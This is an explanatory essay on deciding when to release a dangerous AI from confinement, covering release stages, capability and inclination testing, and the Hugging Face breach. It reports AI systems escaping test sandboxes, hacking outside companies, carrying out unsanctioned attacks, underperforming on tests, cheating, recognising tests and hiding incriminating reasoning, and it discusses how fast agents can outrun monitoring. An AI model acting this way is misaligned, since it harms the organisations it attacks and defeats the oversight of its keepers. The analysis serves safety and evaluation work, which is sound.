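# Deciding whether and when to release a potentially dangerous AI from confinement

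## What it means to confine an AI, and what a release decision decides

Developers of advanced AI usually restrict a new system before they let outsiders use it, and then have to decide whether to release it, to whom, how far and when. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely to the public. Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources, so the article is better evidence of doubt among staff than of what the models would do.

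### Confinement and release

Confinement means restrictions that keep an AI system from affecting the world outside a setting its keepers chose. The keepers are those who hold the system and could restrain it, first the developer and then any authority with power over the developer. A restriction can be physical, such as running the system on a computer with no network connection. It can also be a filter on the system's output, or a limit on its permissions that lets it read a database but not change it. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, use "confinement" only for restrictions built into the AI's own hardware or software, and "containment" for the wider class that includes restraint by other AIs and by society. They note that confinement does not necessarily increase safety.

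Release is any step that gives a system more access to the world, or more people access to it. A developer has released a system to some extent if it connects the system to the internet without adding users, or if it gives a thousand new users access to a system that has no connections.

### Where the question came from

Philosophers took up the question before any AI needed confining. Writers around 2010 imagined an AI far more intelligent than humans, running inside a simulated world where its makers could study it before giving it access to the real one. But a perfect seal would make the system useless, because nobody could even watch it without letting some information out. Early writers also doubted that human keepers could resist persuasion by a much cleverer AI.

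Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treated confinement as one part of a larger scheme for controlling AI. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, Bostrom separated capability control, which limits what an AI can do, from motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Capability control includes boxing (minimizing the AI's contact with the outside world), stunting (limiting its faculties or its information) and tripwires (tests that shut it down if it crosses some boundary). *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) lists methods of motivation selection, which include programming ethical principles directly and teaching the AI to behave within certain constraints.

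The reading-group guide adds that boxing, stunting and tripwires may only delay the problem. While one careful developer keeps its system confined, a less careful one may build an unconfined system that overtakes it. On this view, somebody must eventually decide what to do with the time gained. The guide concedes that this may be too pessimistic, since a confined system might prove almost as useful as a free one, or might help its keepers reach a more stable position.

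Much of this early work treated release as a single decision to let an AI out of its box. Companies later began releasing their systems in stages. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes, from smallest to largest, over nine months, and used the time to study possible harms with outside partners. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) found that developers closed or limited access to language models more often after GPT-2, and that this was especially true of large companies' powerful systems. By the end of November 2026, the same caution extended to internal use. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a new rule under which Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones.

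### The degrees of release

Five degrees of release cover most of what developers do. Each changes what the system can reach and what the people who control it can take back.

- Sealed testing: the developer, or a firm it hires, runs the system in an environment with no intended route to the outside, and nobody relies on it for practical work. While the seal holds, the system reaches nothing and the keepers can stop everything. The seal does not always hold. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* recounts how, in cybersecurity tests run by the firm Irregular, a misconfiguration gave Meta's Muse model internet access and the model hacked another company.
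- Internal deployment: the developer's own staff use the system for practical work. An Anthropic mathematician, Mills reports, used an unreleased research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had stood for more than 150 years. A system at this stage may reach the company's code, data and computing power. The company can withdraw it at any time, though not the effects of work it has already done.
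- Limited release: selected outside users get access on conditions the developer can enforce. OpenAI's work with research partners on GPT-2 is an early case. The system now reaches whatever those users connect it to. The developer can end their access, but Solaiman warns that it cannot fully monitor whether they share their screens or passwords with others.
- General access through the developer's servers: anybody who accepts the terms can use the system, as with ChatGPT, while the model itself stays on the developer's machines. The researcher Toby Shevlane's name for access through a controlled interface is structured access. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) sums up the idea, the developer can enforce policies on use, monitor what people do and revoke their access. It cannot recall an answer that somebody has already read.
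- Open weights: the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone can run and change it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI took this step with its model Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, eleven days after it had opened access through servers, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). Moonshot recommended at least 64 specialised processors to run the model, so few people who could download it could also use it on their own equipment. The step is nonetheless final, since, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) puts it, nobody can revoke an open-weight release.

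A developer can also move from one degree to another without choosing to. In 2022 Stability AI first hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after hosted access began.

The list runs from most to least reversible, but the system's reach does not grow steadily along it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) names three features of a system's surroundings that affect how much damage it could do by itself. Criticality is the importance of the systems the AI deals with, such as a power grid or a cloud computing platform. Access covers its channels to the world, such as an internet connection. Permissions are the actions it may take, such as running code or moving money. An internal research assistant with broad permissions on a company's computing cluster may rank higher on all three than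 a public chatbot that can only write replies, even if a million strangers use the chatbot.

Older classifications tend not to distinguish sealed testing from internal deployment. The lowest of the six levels in Solaiman's gradient, "fully closed", covers both. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) likewise starts its spectrum with systems reserved for a company's internal use. This simplification was fair for models that mostly produced text for a person to read, but it hides the moment when a system that runs code and takes actions first acts on anything real. The companies are divided over whether to keep their strongest models internal permanently, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

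### Capability and inclination

Whether a system is dangerous depends partly on its capability, meaning what it can do when it or a user tries, and partly on its inclination, meaning what it tends to do without being asked or against instructions. Bengio and colleagues call much the same thing "propensity", and stress that a loss of control requires both capabilities and a tendency to use them in ways that conflict with what people intend.

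In an experiment they describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a simple game, and during training the coin always lay in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent had the skill to reach a coin, but training had given it a tendency to go to a particular place. No number of successes with the coin in its usual position would have revealed the difference.

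Capability and inclination therefore need different evidence. To measure capability, testers give the system hard tasks and good tools and record what it achieves. A success shows that the system can do the task, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not bring out its full ability. To learn about inclination, they have to watch what the system does in many situations, including some unlike its training, without steering it towards the behaviour in question. Good behaviour in these tests is reassuring only if the system cannot tell them from real use, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now tell the difference more often than before.

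### Misuse and loss of control

A released system can cause harm through misuse or loss of control. In misuse, people deliberately use the system to cause harm. In loss of control, the system causes harm by acting against its keepers' intentions, and they cannot stop it. Most cases are one or the other, but the two can overlap, since a person might instruct a system to escape human control.

Assessing the risk of misuse requires evidence about what the system can do, who would gain access to it, and whether its safeguards would hold against those people. The system's inclinations matter mainly because they affect how readily it refuses harmful requests. Several companies faced this kind of decision in 2025, when they could not rule out through testing that new models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards.

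To assess the risk of loss of control, the decision-maker also needs evidence about the system's inclinations and about whether its keepers could still intervene. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. According to KTVU, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged between July and September that their models had broken into outside organisations. These incidents are hard to dismiss as proof of capability, but they are weaker evidence of inclination, because a system told to attack practice targets and accidentally given a path to real ones may have thought it was following its instructions. They also weren't loss of control in the full sense, since the companies still held the systems and could shut them down.

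Release also affects the two kinds of harm differently. The risk of misuse grows mainly with the number and variety of people who can use the system, and the risk of losing control mainly with the system's reach and permissions. Internal deployment may therefore carry little risk of misuse but a considerable risk of losing control. The reverse is likely for a public chatbot with no tools.

### The four questions

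A decision about release turns on four questions, and a "yes" to any of them counts against letting the system out:

1. Is the system dangerous, through its capability, its inclination or both?
2. Could it cause mass harm within the response time, the time from the start of a harmful act until someone has noticed it, decided what to do and stopped it?
3. Would release give it the ability to cause such harm, where confinement withholds that ability?
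4. Once it is out, would stopping it be beyond its keepers' power?

The case against release rests on four claims: the system is dangerous, it would do harm faster than anyone could respond, confinement prevents that harm, and nobody could correct a mistaken release. If one claim is false, another can matter much less. If the system is harmless, the other three hardly matter. If its harm would build up over months, keepers with only slow means of stopping it may still have enough time. If release would add nothing to what the system or its users can already do, keeping it confined prevents no harm, and any existing danger needs a different remedy, such as tighter confinement. If the keepers can reliably withdraw the system, they need less certainty that it is harmless before releasing it. They must still be able to act before the harm is done, so an off switch is little help against an attack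 that is over in an hour.

The answers depend on the degree of release and the kind of harm. Suppose a developer has trained a system named Larch to find and repair faults in the software that runs hospitals and power networks. In sealed testing, Larch finds serious faults that human experts had missed. It could help an attacker as readily as a defender, so its capabilities, at least, are dangerous. Because thousands of sites run the same software, an attack could spread among them overnight, while repairs could take weeks.

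The developer first considers a limited release to twenty security firms, through its own servers. The risk of misuse is fairly low because the firms have little reason to attack hospitals, and the developer can see what they ask for and cut any of them off within minutes. General access would give the same skill to people the developer knows nothing about, and the developer might notice an attacker only after the attack had begun. If it released the weights openly, it could not monitor how people used the model or withdraw it, and all four answers would be "yes" for misuse.

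Releasing Larch to the same twenty firms could also risk loss of control. Suppose some of them want to connect Larch to live hospital networks so that it can make repairs by itself. Larch could then affect systems it couldn't reach in the laboratory, and the developer would need to know whether it stays within its task without being told to. The developer could still offer the firms a version that only reports faults and leaves the repairs to people. If attackers already had an equally skilled system from elsewhere, withholding Larch would do much less to prevent misuse, but the developer would know no more than before about what Larch would do on a live network.

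## How dangerous is the system?

An AI's keepers have to estimate how dangerous it is before anyone has seen it do serious harm. They can usually judge what it can do with more confidence than what it is inclined to do.

### What a capability test measures

A dangerous-capability test gives the system a task that stands in for a step towards serious harm. Testers can't let a model attack a real power company, so they build a practice network and record whether the model breaks in, how long it takes and what the attempt costs. For biology, they often use written questions about laboratory work. Some studies also compare people who have the system with people who have only a search engine. Researchers call the difference in performance uplift, and it matters a great deal for misuse because attackers already have textbooks and the internet.

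The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a practice network called Zero Energy. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but two OpenAI models did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

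These results show considerable skill, but they are a poor guide to what the models would do to a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and an error in the set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who cautioned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But AISI regards the scores as a minimum, because better tools, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved them.

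### How developers set thresholds

A test score is more useful for a release decision if the developer has said in advance what level would be too dangerous without further protection. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, calls such levels capability thresholds in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by working backwards from harm, a method described in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines the threshold as the smallest set of capabilities the model would need to do so. For Larch, the imagined model that finds faults in hospital software, one path to harm might be to find an unknown fault, write code to exploit it, and spread that code across thousands of sites. If Larch can do only the first step, and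 attackers can't do the others themselves, it stays below the threshold. But the method can't set a threshold for a path that nobody has foreseen.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ most over cyber attacks. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is at the Critical level if, given suitable tools and access, it can find previously unknown flaws and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems, without a human directing it at every stage. OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at that level in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026. Google DeepMind also has a threshold for cyber misuse. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has removed cyber operations from the capabilities it checks for, and wonders whether it did so because its models would pass every test.

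Even a written definition leaves room for disagreement. As evidence for the Critical rating, OpenAI reported that Astra had combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control of it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing firm Irregular, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but that this ability did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened ones. OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened".

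Their biology thresholds are more alike. According to thezvi, Anthropic's threshold is the ability to help produce known types of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic aims to make a strong argument that small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Thezvi expects the threshold to require strict safeguards on essentially all of Anthropic's future models. Google DeepMind groups chemical and biological weapons with radiological and nuclear ones, which Anthropic no longer checks for. OpenAI treats biological and chemical threats as a separate high-risk area.

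All three policies also cover AI that can do AI research. The danger is less direct, since such a system might help build more dangerous successors faster than anyone could test them. OpenAI lists self-improvement among its high-risk capabilities. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the version the company published in April 2026, puts machine-learning research in the same category as misalignment, in which systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. In thezvi's view, Anthropic's commitments do not reflect the risks of powerful AI, especially in automated research.

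Anthropic has also replaced its fixed safety levels with a general requirement to make a strong case for safety. thezvi objects that a company can always convince itself of such a case if the release matters enough to it. Fixed thresholds, however, become outdated. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* notes that much of the document dates from 2023. Outsiders can still ask whether a model has crossed an outdated threshold and what the developer did next, which is an advantage over a flexible argument.

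### When a low score means little

A low score is only as reliable as the testers' elicitation, which means their efforts to bring out what the system can do. Elicitation includes giving the model suitable tools, enough computing power, and instructions from someone skilled at prompting it. METR counts seven developers whose policies cover elicitation, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

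The effect can be large enough to change a decision. AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual limits on computing power changed how capable models appeared, how hard a task they could solve, and even how fast the field seemed to be advancing. If Larch needs ten hours to find a fault and testers stop it after one, they will record a failure, but an attacker with a bigger budget would find it.

A model might also deliberately underperform on tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this without detection. Researchers had pushed the model to evade detection, so the finding doesn't show that Astra would underperform unprompted, only that OpenAI could not count on noticing if it did. Cheating can also make scores too high. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, and a model that reaches the answer by a shortcut hasn't shown that it can do the task.

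Given this uncertainty, a developer can treat a model as dangerous until tests show otherwise. OpenAI did so with Astra in early August 2026, before it had confirmed the Critical rating. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical capability and paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. It had taken the same approach in 2025, when its models began to show advanced skill in biology. Missing a real danger could have done far more harm than delaying some work over a false alarm.

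### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

A model may answer an expert's question correctly on a written biology test and still be of little use to a beginner at a laboratory bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial measuring how much models actually help beginners.

Researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of objectives, but no instructions on how to reach them. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and ran without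 the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, the study's main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily have arisen by chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62.

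One reason is that participants struggled to get accurate answers. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials for one of the core tasks, and beginners may not know enough to spot such errors. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial is good evidence that high scores on written tests can overstate how much AI helps a beginner, but much weaker evidence that AI gives no help. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as real attackers would. On the other hand, people with more practice might have got more out of the same models.

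Most importantly, the trial tested models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. A December 2025 summary from the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, was less reassuring. It describes AISI's finding that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would once have been beyond them. The two findings are compatible if AI helps with single steps more than with a whole project. The trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared the following February, so a developer that waits for evidence of this quality may have a newer model by then.

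### Testing inclination

After several real incidents in which models attacked outside targets during security exercises, AISI built a simulation to test whether a model is inclined to do the same. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) describe how they used it on Astra before the model's release.

The researchers had an AI model write 100 scenarios. In each, Astra faced a difficult security exercise with a list of permitted targets. Earlier attempts had failed, and an internet connection appeared to be open by accident. Other AI models simulated every response, so nothing outside was real. The team ran each scenario five times. They switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the separate filters OpenAI uses to block harmful activity, to see what the model itself would do.

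GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, although nobody had asked it to. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports a rate of 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, though AISI tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. Some runs reached their limit before the model finished, so longer tests might have produced higher rates.

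Unclear instructions explain part of this behaviour. In the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most in early testing, the team added a sentence forbidding anything not listed as permitted, and complete attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. Without that sentence, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs of the same scenarios. It always received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. The four remaining attacks are harder to excuse, because a model that had merely misread its instructions should have stopped once they were clear.

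AISI says the test's main limitation is simulation awareness: Astra may have acted differently because it had noticed that its surroundings weren't real. Astra often reasoned about whether it was in a simulation, and sometimes gave this as a reason for attacking. Souly and colleagues couldn't tell how much simulation awareness affected the results. Some of the clues Astra cited were its own mistakes. For example, it miscounted the characters in a string and concluded that somebody had made the string up. It also attacked targets that it had earlier described as likely to be real. The 29.2% figure doesn't estimate how often Astra misbehaves in ordinary work, because the researchers had asked for scenarios likely to provoke such attacks.

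OpenAI's own tests ranked the models the other way round. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Both results could be right, because routine coding tasks seldom leave a model stuck with an obvious but forbidden way forward. A low average rate of misbehaviour on ordinary tasks can hide a high rate in rare, frustrating situations, so keepers need to include these when they test a system in the situations that release would create.

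### Why good conduct in confinement is weak evidence

Confinement removes many opportunities to do harm. A system with no access to money can't steal any, so its keepers can learn little from its clean record about what it would do with a company's accounts. A system may also seem well behaved only because it failed to do harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), an AISI study, found that most of the models it tested sometimes took unauthorised actions in simulated exercises, with Anthropic's Mythos 5 doing so most often. When models stopped short of an attack, some gave the reason that it would be harmful or outside the exercise, while others cited practical obstacles, which may disappear on release.

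A system that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. Systems already recognise tests often enough to trouble evaluators. In April 2026 AISI described how an AI agent in one of its sealed environments had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators, despite countermeasures. OpenAI's researchers track "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. They can count only the cases where the model writes this reasoning down, and OpenAI reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

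A worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose Larch's developer thinks there is a 10% chance that Larch is dangerous, in the sense that it would cause serious harm on a live network without instructions to do so. The developer has a test that safe systems pass 95% of the time and dangerous systems pass 30% of the time. Larch passes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new chance that Larch is dangerous:

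(0.10 × 0.30) ÷ (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.03 ÷ 0.885 ≈ 3.4%

Among 1,000 systems like Larch, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe. About 30 of the dangerous ones and 855 of the safe ones would pass, so about 30 of the 885 that pass would be dangerous.

Now suppose that dangerous systems recognise the test and behave well during it, so that they also pass 95% of the time. Then 95 dangerous systems pass along with the 855 safe ones, so a system that passes has a 10% chance (95 out of 950) of being dangerous, the same as before the test. If dangerous systems recognise the test only half the time, they pass 62.5% of the time overall, and a pass lowers the probability to about 6.8%.

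Repeating the test doesn't solve the problem. With the original pass rates, a second, independent pass would lower the probability that the system is dangerous to about 1.1%, but if dangerous systems always recognise the test, a hundred passes leave it at 10%. A perfect record could even count slightly against a system if dangerous systems were better than safe ones at producing it. A critical post on the LessWrong forum, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, similarly argues that some of Astra's apparently improved behaviour may be a warning sign.

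The hardest number to obtain is the pass rate for dangerous systems. Researchers can estimate it by making some models misbehave on purpose and counting how many the test catches. AISI has used a contest of this sort to compare ten methods of detecting deliberate underperformance. However, a system that became dangerous by accident might behave differently from one that researchers made dangerous. OpenAI conceded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that during research it cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm, and so relies heavily on isolation.

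### How many clean runs are enough

Even if a system never recognises a test, rare misbehaviour is hard to rule out. Suppose the system misbehaves with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that all n runs are clean is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly use the value of p at which this chance falls to 5% as an upper bound. For small p, that value is about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Testers who see no failures in n runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3 in n, which is known as the rule of three.

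AISI's design runs each of 100 scenarios five times, for a total of 500 runs. If a model had no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6%, so it could still misbehave up to 6,000 times in a million such tasks. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 runs with no failures, or about 47,000 with one failure. The 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million if each cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt at Zero Energy.

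These figures assume that every run is an independent trial. Five runs of one scenario tend to resemble each other, so 500 runs of AISI's design would provide less evidence than runs of 500 separate situations. The bound also applies only to the mix of situations the testers sampled from. Thirty thousand coding tasks completed without incident would be little evidence of how a model behaves when stuck on a security exercise with an open internet connection. In AISI's simulation, one added sentence cut the rate of complete attacks from 52% to 8%, so a bound that testers established with that sentence in place would be of very little use to users who left it out.

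## Could it cause mass harm before anyone could respond?

A dangerous system may still be safe enough to release if its keepers would catch the harm early. Tests of capability and inclination are not enough to establish this, because their scores don't measure how fast the damage would build up.

Suppose an attacker could use Larch in either of two attacks on hospitals, each of which would eventually disable 10,000 sites. One disables 2,000 sites an hour and the other 10 a day. If the keepers need 12 hours to respond, the fast attack finishes seven hours before they act, while the slow one has disabled five sites by the time they act. A decision-maker who looked only at the worst possible outcome would treat the two attacks alike.

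### Harm time and response time

The comparison is between the time from the first harmful act to mass harm, which can be called the harm time, and the response time, which covers noticing, deciding and stopping. If the harm time is shorter, even a perfect means of stopping the system comes too late. For harm that builds up steadily,

total harm ≈ rate of harm × time until someone stops it

so halving the response time does as much good as halving the rate.

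Many harms accelerate. If an attack starts at one site and the number of affected sites doubles every hour, it reaches 1,024 sites after 10 hours and 8,192 after 13, so a three-hour delay in responding multiplies the harm by eight. Harm can also outlast the attack. Engadget reports that some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered hack.

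How quickly an AI could cause mass harm varies greatly with the kind of harm. A cyberattack can take hours or days, and one attacker can run many copies of a system at once. A biological weapon takes much longer to prepare, but the disease is hard to stop once it is spreading. A system that gains influence gradually might take years to cause harm, and people might not notice it happening.

### The Hugging Face incident

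The best evidence on speed comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with the usual safeguards switched off. The models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were running as agents, copies of a model that each use tools to pursue a task with little supervision. The main times below come from a detailed chronology that OpenAI later published.

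| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain internal data from Hugging Face |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on Hugging Face's servers |
| Early 12 July | Agents have administrative access to several groups of servers |
| 13 July | The intrusion ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent system has attacked it |
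| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI picks up unusual activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack |

The agents went from their first command to wide control in less than 13 hours. Even a talented human hacker would typically need a couple of weeks for such an attack, according to unnamed sources in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*.

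The number of agents helped the attack. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. When one agent worked out how to get data from Hugging Face's servers, hundreds of others were using its method within hours, without the briefing and training that a human team would have needed.

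Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its AI-assisted detection caught the intruders after they had moved through its systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), puts the last action that the company recovered at 14:14 on 13 July. That was about 58 hours after the breach, and the agents had gained wide control in roughly the first 24 hours.

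OpenAI took far longer. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai reported in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* that Hugging Face had contained the attack and called the FBI before OpenAI noticed anything. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the report contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them, and OpenAI's own chronology is consistent with the reported order of events. Eleven and a half days passed between the agents' first access to the internet and the alert of 19 July. The volume of data may be one reason. People familiar with OpenAI's methods told Satter and colleagues that it often runs several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up.

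Some of the delay came from deciding whether to act. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team had seen models reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June an alert led OpenAI's responders to the same kind of hacking test, but the staff on call advised that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. The responders rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July, hours before agents reached the internet again. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed some signals and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

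The incident is strong evidence that agents can gain wide access to a real company before their developer notices, but it did not cause mass harm. The agents reached only five datasets of customer content, which seemed connected to the test. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, who noticed that the agents had issued every destructive command to the company's cloud systems in a trial mode that changes nothing. The defenders were not responsible for this restraint, and an attacker with the same access who wanted to delete everything might have needed only minutes more.

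OpenAI says that the safeguards in its released products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. If so, OpenAI would probably have noticed a customer's agents sooner than it noticed its own, so the 11 days are a poor estimate of how quickly it would respond after releasing an AI through its servers.

### How much extra speed the keepers could match

According to Business Today, OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with new safeguards, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their environment and more than 30 hours before the breach. The 30 minutes are probably counted from an escape on the night of 9 July rather than from the first outside access, which came more than three days before the breach.

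If the agents had worked 10 times faster and the alert had still taken 30 minutes, the 30 hours would have become 3, and the alert would have left two and a half hours to act. At 100 times the speed, the breach would have taken 18 minutes, and the alert would have arrived 12 minutes after it.

However, an alert doesn't stop anything by itself. On 19 July OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. Adding the 30 minutes gives a response time of about six hours. This would have been quick enough for an attack at up to about five times the speed of the real one, but not at 10 times.

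Staff who expect such an attack should be able to act sooner. When another OpenAI model reached the internet during training in September, an alert followed within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. If that person could have stopped the model at once, the response time would have been 18 minutes, just short enough to keep up with agents working 100 times faster. The calculation may also overestimate the time needed to notice an attack, since faster agents might set off an alert sooner. But people would not necessarily make decisions 100 times faster because the agents do.

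### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI has measured how much of an attack a model can complete without human help. In one of its simulated company networks, The Last Ones, an attacker must complete 32 steps to get from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that human experts would need around 20 hours to complete them, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

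When AISI reported the first full completion, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that in later testing, Mythos Preview finished 6 in 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 in 10. Mythos Preview also completed 3 of 10 attempts at a shorter attack on a simulated industrial control system, the kind that runs power plants and factories.

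A success rate of 6 in 10 per attempt understates the danger, because an attacker can make several attempts at the same time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. An attacker could also aim one copy of the AI at each of 100 similar networks and expect to take over about 60.

The 20 hours are human working time, so these completion rates don't measure how fast the models were. On Zero Energy, AISI's harder network, GPT-6 Astra's median successful attempt took 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours, Help Net Security reports. According to Engadget, the newer model's fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An attack of median length that began at 6 p.m. on a Friday would be over by 9:30 a.m. on Saturday.

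The newer model was about 2.8 times as fast as the older one. Two such improvements would make a model nearly eight times as fast, exceeding the fivefold speed-up that a six-hour response could have matched in the Hugging Face case. A few runs on one network can't establish a trend, and running time depends partly on the computers used. Still, AISI sees no evidence that the recent acceleration in cyber capability will slow down, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

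### Do real defences slow an attack?

Simulated networks leave out much of what slows real attackers. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had no security team either, though its machines ran automated protection. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying the results were no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. A model able to complete all 32 steps of an attack would still fail if defenders locked it out after the fifth.

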